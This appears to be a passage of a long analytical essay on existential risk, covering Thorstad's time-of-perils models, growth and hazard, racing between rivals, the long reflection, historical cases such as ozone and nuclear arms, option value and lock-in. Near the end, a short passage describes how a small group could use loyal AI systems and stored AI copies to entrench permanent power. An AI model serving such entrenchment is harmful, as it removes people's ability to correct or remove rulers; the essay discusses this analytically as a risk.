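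In the earlier example, waiting carries a cumulative risk of 0.5 and the step carries a 20% risk, or a cumulative risk of about 0.22. If ζ is 2, the step's cumulative risk rises in proportion to speed, so the total cumulative risk at m times the normal speed is 0.5/m + 0.22m. The chance of survival is 49% at normal speed, peaks at 51% at about one and a half times that speed, and falls to 43% at triple speed. If the risk from waiting were a tenth as large, the safest speed would be slightly under half of normal.

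In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, this rate is positive whenever there is any state risk. The newsletter concludes that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun", but this goes too far, because a positive rate can be well below today's.

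In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies the distinction to AI. A model has more chances to do serious harm the longer it is in use, while training a stronger model adds a risk that depends on how much stronger it is. Spreading the same improvement over more months therefore increases the risk from use without reducing the risk from training.

A pause used for safety research is different, because the knowledge it produces can make every later model safer. In Gan's scenario, which uses the judgements of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, advancing at full speed for 18 months carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to 8% if a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the same path while using any spare computing power for more safety research. This is true even if the research is only just productive enough for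 the plan to work, but nobody has measured how productive it is.

### What a safer century is worth

Getting through a dangerous period faster helps only if a safer one follows. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines what happens if none does. In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, so the future is worth four centuries if the risk is 20% per century and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

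Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, which is the value of that century plus the expected value of those after it. The benefit of the cut is the product of the two, f × v, which does not depend on r. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and removing it completely is worth only one century.

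This is a problem for anyone who thinks both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Assuming that later centuries will be better doesn't help much. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. With a risk of 0.2%, the same proportional cut would be worth 50 centuries under the first assumption and about 50,000 under the second. Even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century if the risk starts at 20%.

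Thorstad finds that a time of perils can restore the astronomical value only if that period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 20 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
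|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend, but can expect a long life afterwards, should do a great deal to survive until Monday. If the risk will stay that high all year, that person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

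A tenth of the value of a century is still a lot by ordinary standards, and Thorstad accepts that some measures may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today.

The long-term argument does not require certainty that we live in a time of perils. A 10% chance of the most favourable case in the table, worth 160 centuries, adds 16 centuries to the expected value. Doubt about the hypothesis therefore defeats the argument only if one thinks the hypothesis very unlikely, or refuses to let small chances of enormous gains decide the matter.

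### Whether the danger will fall

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to control its power. Thorstad objects that neither explains how greater wisdom would reduce the risk so much or so soon. Suppose countries learned to care about all of humanity. A country with 5% of the world's people would then have twenty times as many people to protect, but cutting the risk from 20% to 0.1% requires a two-hundredfold reduction. Greater concern also doesn't reduce risk in proportion, since countries may run out of highly effective safety measures.

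Parfit's argument that space settlement will make us safe works best for natural disasters, because an asteroid is unlikely to hit two planets at once. But Ord puts all natural existential risk at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risk. An engineered disease could travel to Mars with the settlers, and a hostile superintelligence could presumably follow them. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but we probably won't have them for millennia. If the time of perils lasted until then, it would be too long for the safety that followed to be worth much today.

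Growing wealth offers a more detailed reason for hope. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an early draft, proposed that risk first rises and then falls as societies get richer. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve. In the 2024 version, a planner chooses how much possible consumption to give up for safety, whether by banning risky products or by paying for protection:

hazard rate = constant × A^α × (share consumed)^β

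A is now the most that society could consume with its technology. Since α is positive, better technology raises the hazard if policy stays the same. The model also requires β to be greater than α, so that society can reduce the hazard by keeping consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety.

A poor society spends everything on consumption, and the hazard rises with technology. As the society gets richer, it values extra consumption less and survival more. If the curvature of utility is 1.5, each fourfold rise in consumption halves the value of consuming another 1%, while the value of continued survival approaches a ceiling. A planner who balances consumption and survival will eventually halve the hazard each time consumption quadruples.

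The curvature must be above 1 for humanity to have any chance of surviving forever. If it is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep the cumulative risk finite. If it is lower, the hazard never falls to zero.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a curvature of 1.5, growth of 2%, a discount rate on future wellbeing of 2% and a hazard of about 0.1% a year today. The hazard peaks in about 25 years, then eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year. The chance of long-term survival is about 65%, and more than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak, spread over several centuries.

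A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of long-term survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. It also raises the risk over the next 25 years from about 3.5% to about 4%, because the world reaches peak risk sooner. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the forum post that presented the first draft, noticed the same pattern over a hundred years. People who care mainly about their own lifetimes could therefore have a safety reason to oppose growth that people with a long value horizon would welcome.

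Thorstad objected that the early model treated consumption as the source of the danger, while the most worrying risks come from technologies such as AI and synthetic biology. In the 2024 version, technology raises the hazard directly, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers the objection. But they still assume that giving up enough consumption can make any technology safe. Thorstad's example of asteroid deflection shows why that may be false, since equipment that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

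A bigger difficulty is that nobody plans for the whole world. Safety benefits every country, so each would like the others to pay for it. Suppose the planner in the same simulation counted only one-twentieth of the loss from a catastrophe, as a country with 5% of the world's people might. The hazard would peak about a century later, and the chance of long-term survival would fall from 65% to about 2%. On these numbers, getting countries to count the whole loss matters far more than speeding up growth.

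Rivalry can also make rich, patient decision makers take too much risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two companies that earn more when their technology improves and less when their rival's does. The risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced company, so the risk continues until both stop improving their technology. Beyond a certain point, each would prefer to stop if the other did.

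If each company can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop after a limited advance. If they find out slowly enough, they may race until disaster strikes, and if each is sufficiently convinced that its rival will never stop, that is the only possible outcome. Better monitoring usually helps, though at some levels of trust it can tempt each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

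This can happen even when both companies are rich, so growth alone won't solve it. Wealth could pay for inspectors, but the companies would still have to let them in. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can reverse their result, though they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. A race that neither side can safely leave may be such a failure.

A time of perils is therefore possible, but nobody has shown that we are in one. Wealth gives some reason to expect the risk to fall, although in the simulation the fall takes centuries and depends on almost complete global coordination. An enforceable agreement between rivals could reduce the risk much sooner. Thorstad leaves open whether advanced AI could end the danger by putting one entity in control of civilisation, which would create other dangers.

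### Classifying a real technology

The most useful question about a technology is how much of its danger would remain next year if all development stopped today. Almost all the danger from nuclear arsenals would remain, while an experiment that nobody has run yet would pose none. An estimate of the danger over a whole century can mislead here, because much of that danger may come from things that nobody has built yet.

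The next question is what would end the danger, and whether faster progress would bring that end sooner too. A vaccine may come sooner if biology advances faster, but a treaty probably won't. If the danger comes from taking a particular step, it matters whether haste makes the step riskier and whether anyone will use a delay to make it safer. It also matters who decides how much risk to take and how much of the loss they would suffer, since a company or country that would bear only a small part of the loss will usually accept too much risk.

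Accidents and near misses can show that people have misclassified a risk. If they treat a technology as a single risky launch but serious incidents continue long after it, they are ignoring a state risk. If incidents cluster around new versions and then stop, the danger probably comes from the steps, and hurrying to the next version won't reduce it. What looked like a single step may also be one of many. Ten releases with a 2% risk each carry a combined risk of about 18%, whether they take one year or twenty.

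A pause has not improved safety if the estimated risk of a launch is the same afterwards. It is also a bad sign if people keep predicting that the danger will soon end while the yearly risk stays the same. They may be planning for a time of perils in a world that is closer to Thorstad's simplest model, where every generation faces the same risk.

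## Judging what later generations will be able to do

The government in the invented case should leave the complete remedy to people fifty years from now only if they are likely to do the job better. There is good reason to expect that they will, because later generations have usually had more knowledge, more money and better tools than their ancestors, and have often behaved better, at least by our standards. How much these advantages help depends on the danger.

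### Knowledge, money and tools

The physicist David Deutsch makes the boldest case for relying on knowledge. Quillette's *The Unconstrained Vision of David Deutsch* (2019) explains his view that people can bring about any physical change the laws of physics allow, provided they know how. If some change stayed out of reach whatever anyone knew, the reason would itself be a law of physics. He concludes that all evils come from a lack of knowledge. In his interview with Horgan, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he applied this even to war, which he thinks people can end.

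If Deutsch is right, a complete remedy for the 1-in-500 technology is possible unless physics forbids it, but it may not come soon enough. In *The Principle of Optimism*, an extract from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch explains our failures by saying that "we did not know enough, in time". Humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving to use the remedy if it takes fifty years to find, and about a 37% chance if it takes five hundred.

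Deutsch doesn't recommend waiting. He told Horgan that his greatest worry was weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people with evil ideologies, along with the lack of any plan to defend against them. On climate change, he would put geoengineering first, protecting people from the effects second and cutting emissions third. His optimism is mainly a reason to do research quickly, because the knowledge will never be produced if every generation leaves the research to the next.

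People also have to use what they know. Deutsch and Rees (2015) disagreed about this in their debate, *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment*. The astronomer Martin Rees was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics. Deutsch could answer that bad politics is another kind of ignorance, since nobody has yet discovered how to make rivals cooperate reliably. That may be true, but we still don't know when anyone will discover how to do this.

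A more modest argument is that later people will know more about the particular danger they face. The economist Robin Hanson gave this as one reason not to put much effort into AI risk yet, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019.

Later people will probably be richer as well. In *Costs and Benefits of Greenhouse Gas Reduction*, Schelling (1998) argued that future generations will find it easier than the present one to pay for cutting emissions. Suppose a remedy costs 2% of everyone's income today. If incomes grow by 2% a year and the price stays the same, people in a hundred years can buy the remedy for about 0.3% of their income. But if the problem gets worse and the price rises by 4% a year, the remedy will cost them about 14%. Greater wealth is therefore a reason to wait only if incomes grow faster than the cost of the remedy, and if a remedy is still possible.

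Later generations may be richer than their own ancestors but no richer than the people who pay to protect them. In *Intergenerational and International Discounting*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2000) pointed out that rich countries would pay for the cuts for at least fifty years, while most of the benefit would go to countries that are now poor. Suppose people in a poor country earn $2,000 a year and their incomes grow by 3% a year. In fifty years their successors will earn about $8,800, which is over four times as much but still far less than a taxpayer earning $50,000 today.

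Schelling compared cutting emissions for later generations to foreign aid, but the recipients might not choose aid in this form. In an Econlib article's example, rich countries spend $200 billion a year on cutting emissions to help poor countries fifty years later. The article suggests that the poor countries would probably ask for the money now. Tol (2026) says in *The neglected contributions of Thomas C. Schelling to the economics of climate change* that economists have largely ignored this part of Schelling's work. Schelling also asked why people in rich countries care about the descendants of people they don't care about today. Economic development may well protect those descendants from storms and failed harvests better than emissions cuts would, but it would do much less against a danger that kills rich and poor alike.

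Better tools can make a hard problem easy. Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, and researchers took about two years to find the virus that causes it. After China reported a new pneumonia on the last day of 2019, researchers published the genome of the virus within two weeks, and a vaccine trial began in March 2020. But the same progress helps people who want to cause harm. In 2017 a Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000.

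Tools also don't improve just because time passes. Electricity from new solar plants became about 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2023, partly because governments such as Germany's had subsidised solar panels while they were expensive, which gave manufacturers a market and a chance to learn. If everyone had waited for cheap panels, the panels would have stayed expensive for longer.

### Better values and the long reflection

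The most ambitious hope is that later people will have better values. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker quotes MacAskill on Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery. MacAskill thinks we are probably making mistakes that will seem just as terrible to our descendants. If so, we should be reluctant to make permanent choices before anyone has noticed those mistakes.

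The long reflection, the second stage of Ord's plan, would give people time to find those mistakes. Once existential risk was low, humanity would put off choices it couldn't reverse, such as settling other star systems or redesigning human biology, until it was reasonably sure what it wanted. Proposed lengths range from a few centuries to a million years. MacAskill has imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which is only a hundred-thousandth of a billion-year future.

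In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one participant connects the long reflection to Bostrom's argument about delay. Launching a superintelligence with the values of 2025 might itself be an existential catastrophe if those values turned out to be badly wrong, so a society that was wise enough and able to coordinate would be willing to wait for millennia.

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that nobody could hold back irreversible change long enough for such a reflection. Small local choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that people could undo only at enormous cost. Nobody voted to make whole cities depend on cars, for example, but rebuilding those cities would now be ruinously expensive. A government can reduce the risk of nuclear war by controlling a few activities, but it would have to control almost everything to prevent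 gradual changes like these.

Ord hopes to manage with a bare minimum of binding international rules, but Hanson thinks the long reflection would require an actual world government. He also expects people who grew up in a static society to come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

A defender in the forum discussion replies that the reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only irreversible ones. Another participant answers that almost nothing except extinction is irreversible if people are willing to make any sacrifice to reverse it. The proposal therefore depends heavily on which changes its supporters would forbid. A ban on anything that might gradually alter people's values would affect daily life, unlike a ban on sending settlers to other galaxies.

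Stocker's main objection is that humanity may not be able to become safe first and make its momentous choices afterwards, as proposed. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government or a single dominant power, and whether to create one is the kind of question people would want to reflect on first. Likewise, if people need to enhance their own minds in order to reflect well, they would have to decide whether to do so before that reflection.

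Stocker also doubts that people would see the project through. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, and most of them would make sacrifices without living to see the result. If each generation had a 1% chance of abandoning the reflection, the chance of completing it would be less than 1%. The real chance might be lower still, because the first group to break the agreement and settle the galaxy could gain an enormous advantage. Anyone who expected others to do this would have a reason to go first. A reflection lasting only five generations, each with the same 1% risk, would have a 95% chance of being completed. Stocker considers whether a powerful enough computer could do the work in days, but people would first have to take the risks of building it.

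There may also be no single answer. Stocker draws on Isaiah Berlin, who argued that some good ways of life exclude others. Athens gave its citizens political participation and personal liberty, while Sparta demanded military discipline, and more thought will not produce a city with all the virtues of both. The philosophers of the long reflection might also defend whatever their own society depended on, as Aristotle defended slavery.

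MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one option among several. His essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a "viatopia" as an intermediate state from which society is on course for a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. His provisional list of ingredients includes very little catastrophic risk, an ability to avoid war, many open options and public debate in which better arguments tend to win. A society could have all of these and keep changing, which avoids much of Hanson's objection. Stocker's objection remains, because people still have to make large political choices to reach a viatopia.

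### Whether later people would agree about what is good

Time to think helps only if it leads people to better aims and they act on them. MacAskill and several co-authors examined how likely this is in the essay series *Better Futures*. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) separates the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century from the value of the future if we do avoid one.

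Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, can expect to achieve 10% of the value of the best possible future. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Removing all the risk would raise it to 10%, but so would leaving the risk alone and raising the value of survival from 10% to 12.5%. Moorhouse and MacAskill think there is a lot of room to raise the value of survival, because only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best.

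Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that most people in later generations probably wouldn't find that narrow range by themselves. To do so, they would have to agree on an accurate view of what makes the future good and care enough to act on it.

People today widely agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both support curing malaria. With far greater power, the first might aim for endless bliss and the second for lives full of plans and ambitions. The essay compares this to people who start from the same place and each walk in any direction. They will still be close together after ten metres, but that is no reason to expect them to be close after a hundred miles.

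Past moral progress seems to be better evidence. Slavery has lost its defenders, and far more countries have at least the forms of democracy. But we judge history by the values it gave us, so people shaped by a different history might also have seen theirs as progress. And some of the progress happened because the victims could protest, strike and persuade. Chickens can't, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Designers might one day create digital workers that never complain, even when mistreated.

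Wealth may not make people much more generous either. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Patient altruists might gradually own more of the world because they save more, but patient people can have bad aims too, and the most important decisions may come before their savings have grown.

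The essay's central argument is a dilemma about ethics. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, they may be so strange or demanding that people won't act on them, or will prefer not to learn them. If instead what is good depends on what each person would want after reflection, there is little reason to expect different people to want exactly the same things.

People with different aims could still trade. One group might turn the Milky Way into a comfortable human utopia while another used the remaining galaxies for something most people would find bizarre, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Threats could ruin this arrangement. A group that didn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who did care handed over resources. After considering these arguments, MacAskill puts the expected value of a surviving future at 5% to 10% of the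 best possible, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1%.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum reply, objects that the argument assumes people discover moral truth through reflection. If they discover it through some kind of moral sense, more thinking may not help, and advice from an AI that lacks this sense could do harm. The reply also calls much of the series too speculative, since nobody knows what the world will look like after such a large change.

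A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* agrees that the best futures are a narrow target but questions whether anyone should aim for them. Forethought compares humanity to a ship looking for a small island. The reader suggests that if the ship will probably miss the island, the crew might do better to improve the ship and keep moving into better waters. Moorhouse, replying to someone else in the thread, says that a future with only a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value could still be wildly better than the world today.

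Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, which criticises a later essay by MacAskill, doubts that a theorist can work out the best future. It follows John Stuart Mill in arguing that people learn which lives are worth living by trying different ones and arguing about the results. If this is right, later generations need the freedom to experiment and don't have to converge on one view of the best future. We also have reason to trust them, because they will have tried things that we haven't.

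Handling a dangerous technology requires much less agreement than reaching the best possible future, because people who disagree completely about what to do with distant galaxies can still agree that they don't want to die in an accident. Forethought's argument gives more reason to doubt that later people will protect those who can't speak for themselves, including the generations after them. But it doesn't justify settling humanity's values now, because people today are no closer to agreement.

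### Metals and the ozone layer

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon made a bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected a growing population to run short of resources. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more in 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay if they cost less. The world gained about 800 million people during the decade, but all five prices fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

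Simon argued that high prices lead people to open new mines, use less metal and find substitutes. This did happen, but he was also lucky. Prices in 1980 were unusually high, and an international agreement that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. When economists reran the bet for ten-year periods since 1900, Ehrlich won slightly more than 60% of them.

The price of metals over one decade is therefore poor evidence for trusting the future, and the amount people produced is better evidence. World copper production grew about thirtyfold between 1900 and 2008, including in decades when Ehrlich would have won his bet. But a copper shortage is an unusually easy problem to leave to later generations, because prices rise long before the metal runs out and anyone who finds a substitute can get rich. Preventing an engineered pandemic usually doesn't bring that kind of reward.

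The ozone layer was a harder case, because no price rose as it thinned. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1987, while researchers were still arguing about the cause, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. Strong evidence that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss came within months.

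Governments then tightened the treaty, agreeing in 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000 and in 1992 to move the date for rich countries to 1996. According to the 2022 scientific assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA estimated in 2009 that, without any controls, two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065.

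The generation that discovered the damage CFCs do to the ozone layer also acted on it, thirteen years after the first warning, though people sometimes cite this success as a reason to trust later generations. That generation left its successors a smaller problem, a treaty they could strengthen and instruments for checking compliance. In 2018, measurements from those instruments showed that somebody was releasing a banned CFC again. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

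It also helped that only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and that they could develop substitutes. American government economists also calculated that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more to the United States than the cuts would cost. Even so, the ozone layer is recovering slowly, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for fifty to a hundred years. Waiting for complete proof would have added to this long-lasting damage.

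### Carbon removal and nuclear weapons

Climate change is a test of Schelling's expectation. The average person is now about 50% richer than in 1998, and clean electricity is far cheaper, so Schelling was right that later people would find it easier to cut emissions. But the world has not used its greater wealth to solve the problem. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen from about 24 billion tonnes to about 38 billion. Some countries have done much better, including Britain, which has roughly halved its emissions since 1990.

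Many climate plans let the world emit too much now and assume that later generations will take carbon dioxide back out of the air. In 2015 the climate scientist Kevin Anderson counted 400 scenarios with at least an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C, and 344 of them relied on removing carbon on a large scale. In *The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016), Anderson and Glen Peters called this "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". If removal doesn't work at that scale, later generations will have to live with the extra warming.

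In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported that pathways limiting warming to 1.5°C, with little or no overshoot, involve removing 100 billion to 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere this century. The 2024 edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* estimated that people were removing about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, almost all of it by planting and managing forests, which can burn down. Newer methods, such as machines that filter the air, removed about 1.3 million tonnes a year, which is as much as the world emits from fossil fuels in about eighteen minutes.

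It is too early to say that the gamble has failed. If the newer methods doubled their output every two years, they would reach 5 billion tonnes a year in about 24 years. But even at $100 a tonne, much less than filtering the air costs today, that would cost $500 billion a year, and the people paying would be cleaning up emissions that mostly benefited others.

Nuclear weapons have been a problem for every generation since 1945. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. The world's arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. By the start of 2025 they had fallen to about 12,200, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Much of this improvement came in the years around the end of the Cold War.

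Later governments have not kept up that progress. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and the institute estimated in 2025 that China had at least 600 warheads and was adding about 100 a year. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement in force. Even that treaty had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, or 3,100 in total, which is more than the 500 to 2,000 at which Sagan feared a climatic catastrophe.

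Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but luck played a part. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a senior officer on a Soviet submarine reportedly talked its captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of incoming American missiles was false, although he had no way to be sure. Eighty years without a nuclear war would not be surprising even if the danger were quite high. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% each year, the world would still have a 45% chance of going eighty years without one.

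These cases suggest that later generations do well when damage is gradual, visible and reversible. Metal shortages and ozone loss both fit this description, though the ozone layer takes decades to recover. A nuclear war would be sudden and mostly irreversible, and generations of effort have reduced that danger without ending it. But later generations have handled climate change badly so far, even though it is gradual and easy to measure.

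Part of the reason is that warming is very hard to reverse, but incentives probably matter at least as much. People who use copper pay the higher price themselves, and replacing CFCs affected only a few industries. Fossil fuels, by contrast, run most of the economy, and each country pays for its own cuts while getting only a small share of the benefit. Four well-known cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they give little support for leaving successors a sudden and permanent danger like the one the technology poses in the invented case. There, a year without a catastrophe would look the same whether the risk was 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000.

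### Failures that leave no record

History is also a biased sample. If an earlier generation had made a mistake that killed everyone, nobody would be here to study it. Anyone who looks back will therefore find that humanity has survived every danger so far.

If 1,000 civilisations each faced ten dangers in turn, with a 20% chance of extinction each time, about 107 would survive all ten. Historians in each surviving civilisation would find ten successes and no failures. A common rule of thumb for estimating a chance from a short record is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Historians who used it would put the risk from the next danger at 1 in 12, when it is still 1 in 5.

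Philosophers disagree about how much survivors can learn from having survived. Survival is more likely if the dangers are small, so it seems to be some evidence that they are. But survivors could never have observed the opposite result, so some philosophers give that evidence little or no weight.

Failures that leave witnesses are more informative. They include near misses, such as those of 1962 and 1983, and disasters that kill many people but not everyone. Most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors, so the absence of one since 1945 is better evidence than humanity's survival.

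Small societies sometimes disappear while others remain to record it. Norse settlers arrived in Greenland in the 980s and lived there for more than four centuries. By about 1450 their settlements were empty, for reasons historians still debate. Until then, every Norse generation there could have said that their people had always survived.

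## Finding the choices that cannot wait

Later generations can use their greater knowledge and wealth only on choices that are still open when they inherit them. Before the government in the invented case leaves any decision to people fifty years from now, it should work out which of today's choices will be gone by then. Choices can be lost by acting too soon or by waiting too long.

### The value of waiting to learn

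Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can recommend the wrong choice when a decision is irreversible and more information is coming. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. People who preserve the land can still build a dam if they later learn that it would be worth more, but once they build it, they can't get the land back, even if they learn that the land was worth more. Preserving the land therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. This value comes entirely from being able to use what one learns, so it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, reached a similar result.

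Suppose a new technology has a 70% chance of being benign, which would be worth 10, and a 30% chance of being irreversibly harmful, which would be worth −15. Deploying it now has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5, so deploying now is better than never deploying. Waiting is better still if the government can learn during one period whether the technology is benign, even if the delay loses 3 in value. The government will then deploy the technology only if it is benign, so waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 3 = 4.

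If the loss from waiting is 5, waiting is worth only 2, and the government should deploy now. The two choices are equally good when the loss is 4.5, the expected harm that waiting avoids (0.3 × 15).

This result depends on how much the government learns. If tests would catch a harmful technology only half the time, waiting at a cost of 3 is worth 1.75, less than deploying now. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anybody developed the land. But sometimes nobody can tell whether a technology is harmful until people use it. Waiting then still has a cost of 3 but leaves the government with the same risk, so it is worth −0.5. A small trial might be better if any harm stays within the trial. Exposing a tenth of the population would reduce the expected harm from 4.5 to 0.45.

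Arrow, Fisher and Henry studied simple cases, such as all-or-nothing choices, but many real decisions are about how much to do. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the extra reason for caution applies to more of these decisions than economists had recognised, though it may not apply when people care a lot about keeping their consumption steady from year to year.

### When the chance to protect runs out

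Waiting to learn more can mean losing a chance to protect people, although people often use option value as an argument for waiting. In 2003, health workers ended the SARS epidemic by isolating patients and tracing their contacts, after about 8,100 known cases. By the spring of 2020, COVID-19 had spread too widely for the same methods to eliminate it worldwide.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a danger is real and will cause a loss of 15, and that a protective measure costing 2 would prevent it. If the government can still buy the measure after learning the truth, it should wait, because it will pay the 2 only if the danger is real, for an expected cost of 0.6. If the measure is available only now, waiting carries an expected loss of 4.5, so the government should pay the 2 now, even though the money will probably be wasted.

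Usually nobody knows whether the measure will still be available. If q is the chance that it will be, then:

expected cost of waiting = 0.3 × [2q + 15(1 − q)]

This is less than 2 only if q is above about 64%, so a government that is 60% sure it could act later should act now.

Spending on protection can be irreversible too. The OECD gives the example of investment in a fishing fleet, which is hard to use for anything else. Since there may be no reversible option, the government has to compare the permanent losses from acting with those from waiting.

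### Survival and the power to correct mistakes

Extinction is the clearest case of an irreversible loss. Bostrom argued in 2013 that people who are unsure what they ultimately value have a strong reason to preserve humanity's ability to find out. The argument can appeal even to someone who suspects that the future will contain more misery than happiness. If humanity survives, wiser successors could find out whether that is true and change course.

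Suppose a pessimist thinks survival could lead to 100 equally likely futures, of which 40 go well and are worth 1 each, and 60 go badly and are worth −1 each. Extinction is worth 0. Survival is then worth −0.2 on average, so the pessimist has no reason to prefer it. If later generations could always recognise a bad future and bring it up to 0, survival would be worth 0.4 on average, and the pessimist would have a reason to prefer it.

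However, a future may go badly because the people in charge don't care about its victims or can't help them. Suppose successors are willing and able to correct serious mistakes in half of the 100 futures, but that these are the 40 good ones, which need correction least, and only 10 of the bad ones. Survival is then worth −0.1.

This objection matters most to people who are unsure whether survival is good, since anyone who expects the future to go well already has enough reason to protect it. It also shows why survival may not be enough. Later people can correct our mistakes only if someone makes sure they keep the power to do so, and Forethought's doubts that they will converge on good values are a reason not to assume they will use that power.

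### How strong the evidence for lock-in is

Greaves and Tarsney observe that extinction has a clear lock-in mechanism, while most attempts to influence the far future in other ways rely on speculation about very long causal chains. Claims about other kinds of lock-in need evidence that something would hold a situation in place for a very long time.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several possible mechanisms in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up research, including AI research, so much that a century of technological progress might take less than ten years.

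One possibility is that a small group takes power and never loses it. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped supporting Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled for 24 years, and he fled the capital the same day. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a ruler with an army and a bureaucracy of loyal AI systems would no longer face that danger. Small groups have seized countries many times, but no ruler has yet managed without human supporters, so the claim that such a regime could last indefinitely is a forecast.

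Institutions have a better record of lasting for centuries. Every US state has had two senators since 1789, and under the Constitution no state can lose its equal representation without its consent. Wyoming has as many senators as California, which has more than sixty times as many people. Still, wars and revolutions have destroyed most of the world's old governments. A world government would have no foreign rivals, so it might last much longer, but nobody has tried one.

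People could also use technology to lock in their values. Later judges can reinterpret a constitution, but computers already routinely make exact copies of AI systems, so a regime could in principle store a copy of an AI system that pursues its aims and restore it whenever the system's aims began to drift. No one knows whether an AI system would keep the same aims through decades of learning and unfamiliar situations, and developers can't yet reliably give AI systems the aims they intend.

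Existing technology offers good evidence of a milder kind of lock-in. In the 1990s, engineers published a replacement for the internet's address system because addresses were running out, but about half of Google's users still connect through the old system. Replacing it is possible but slow and expensive because so much else depends on it.

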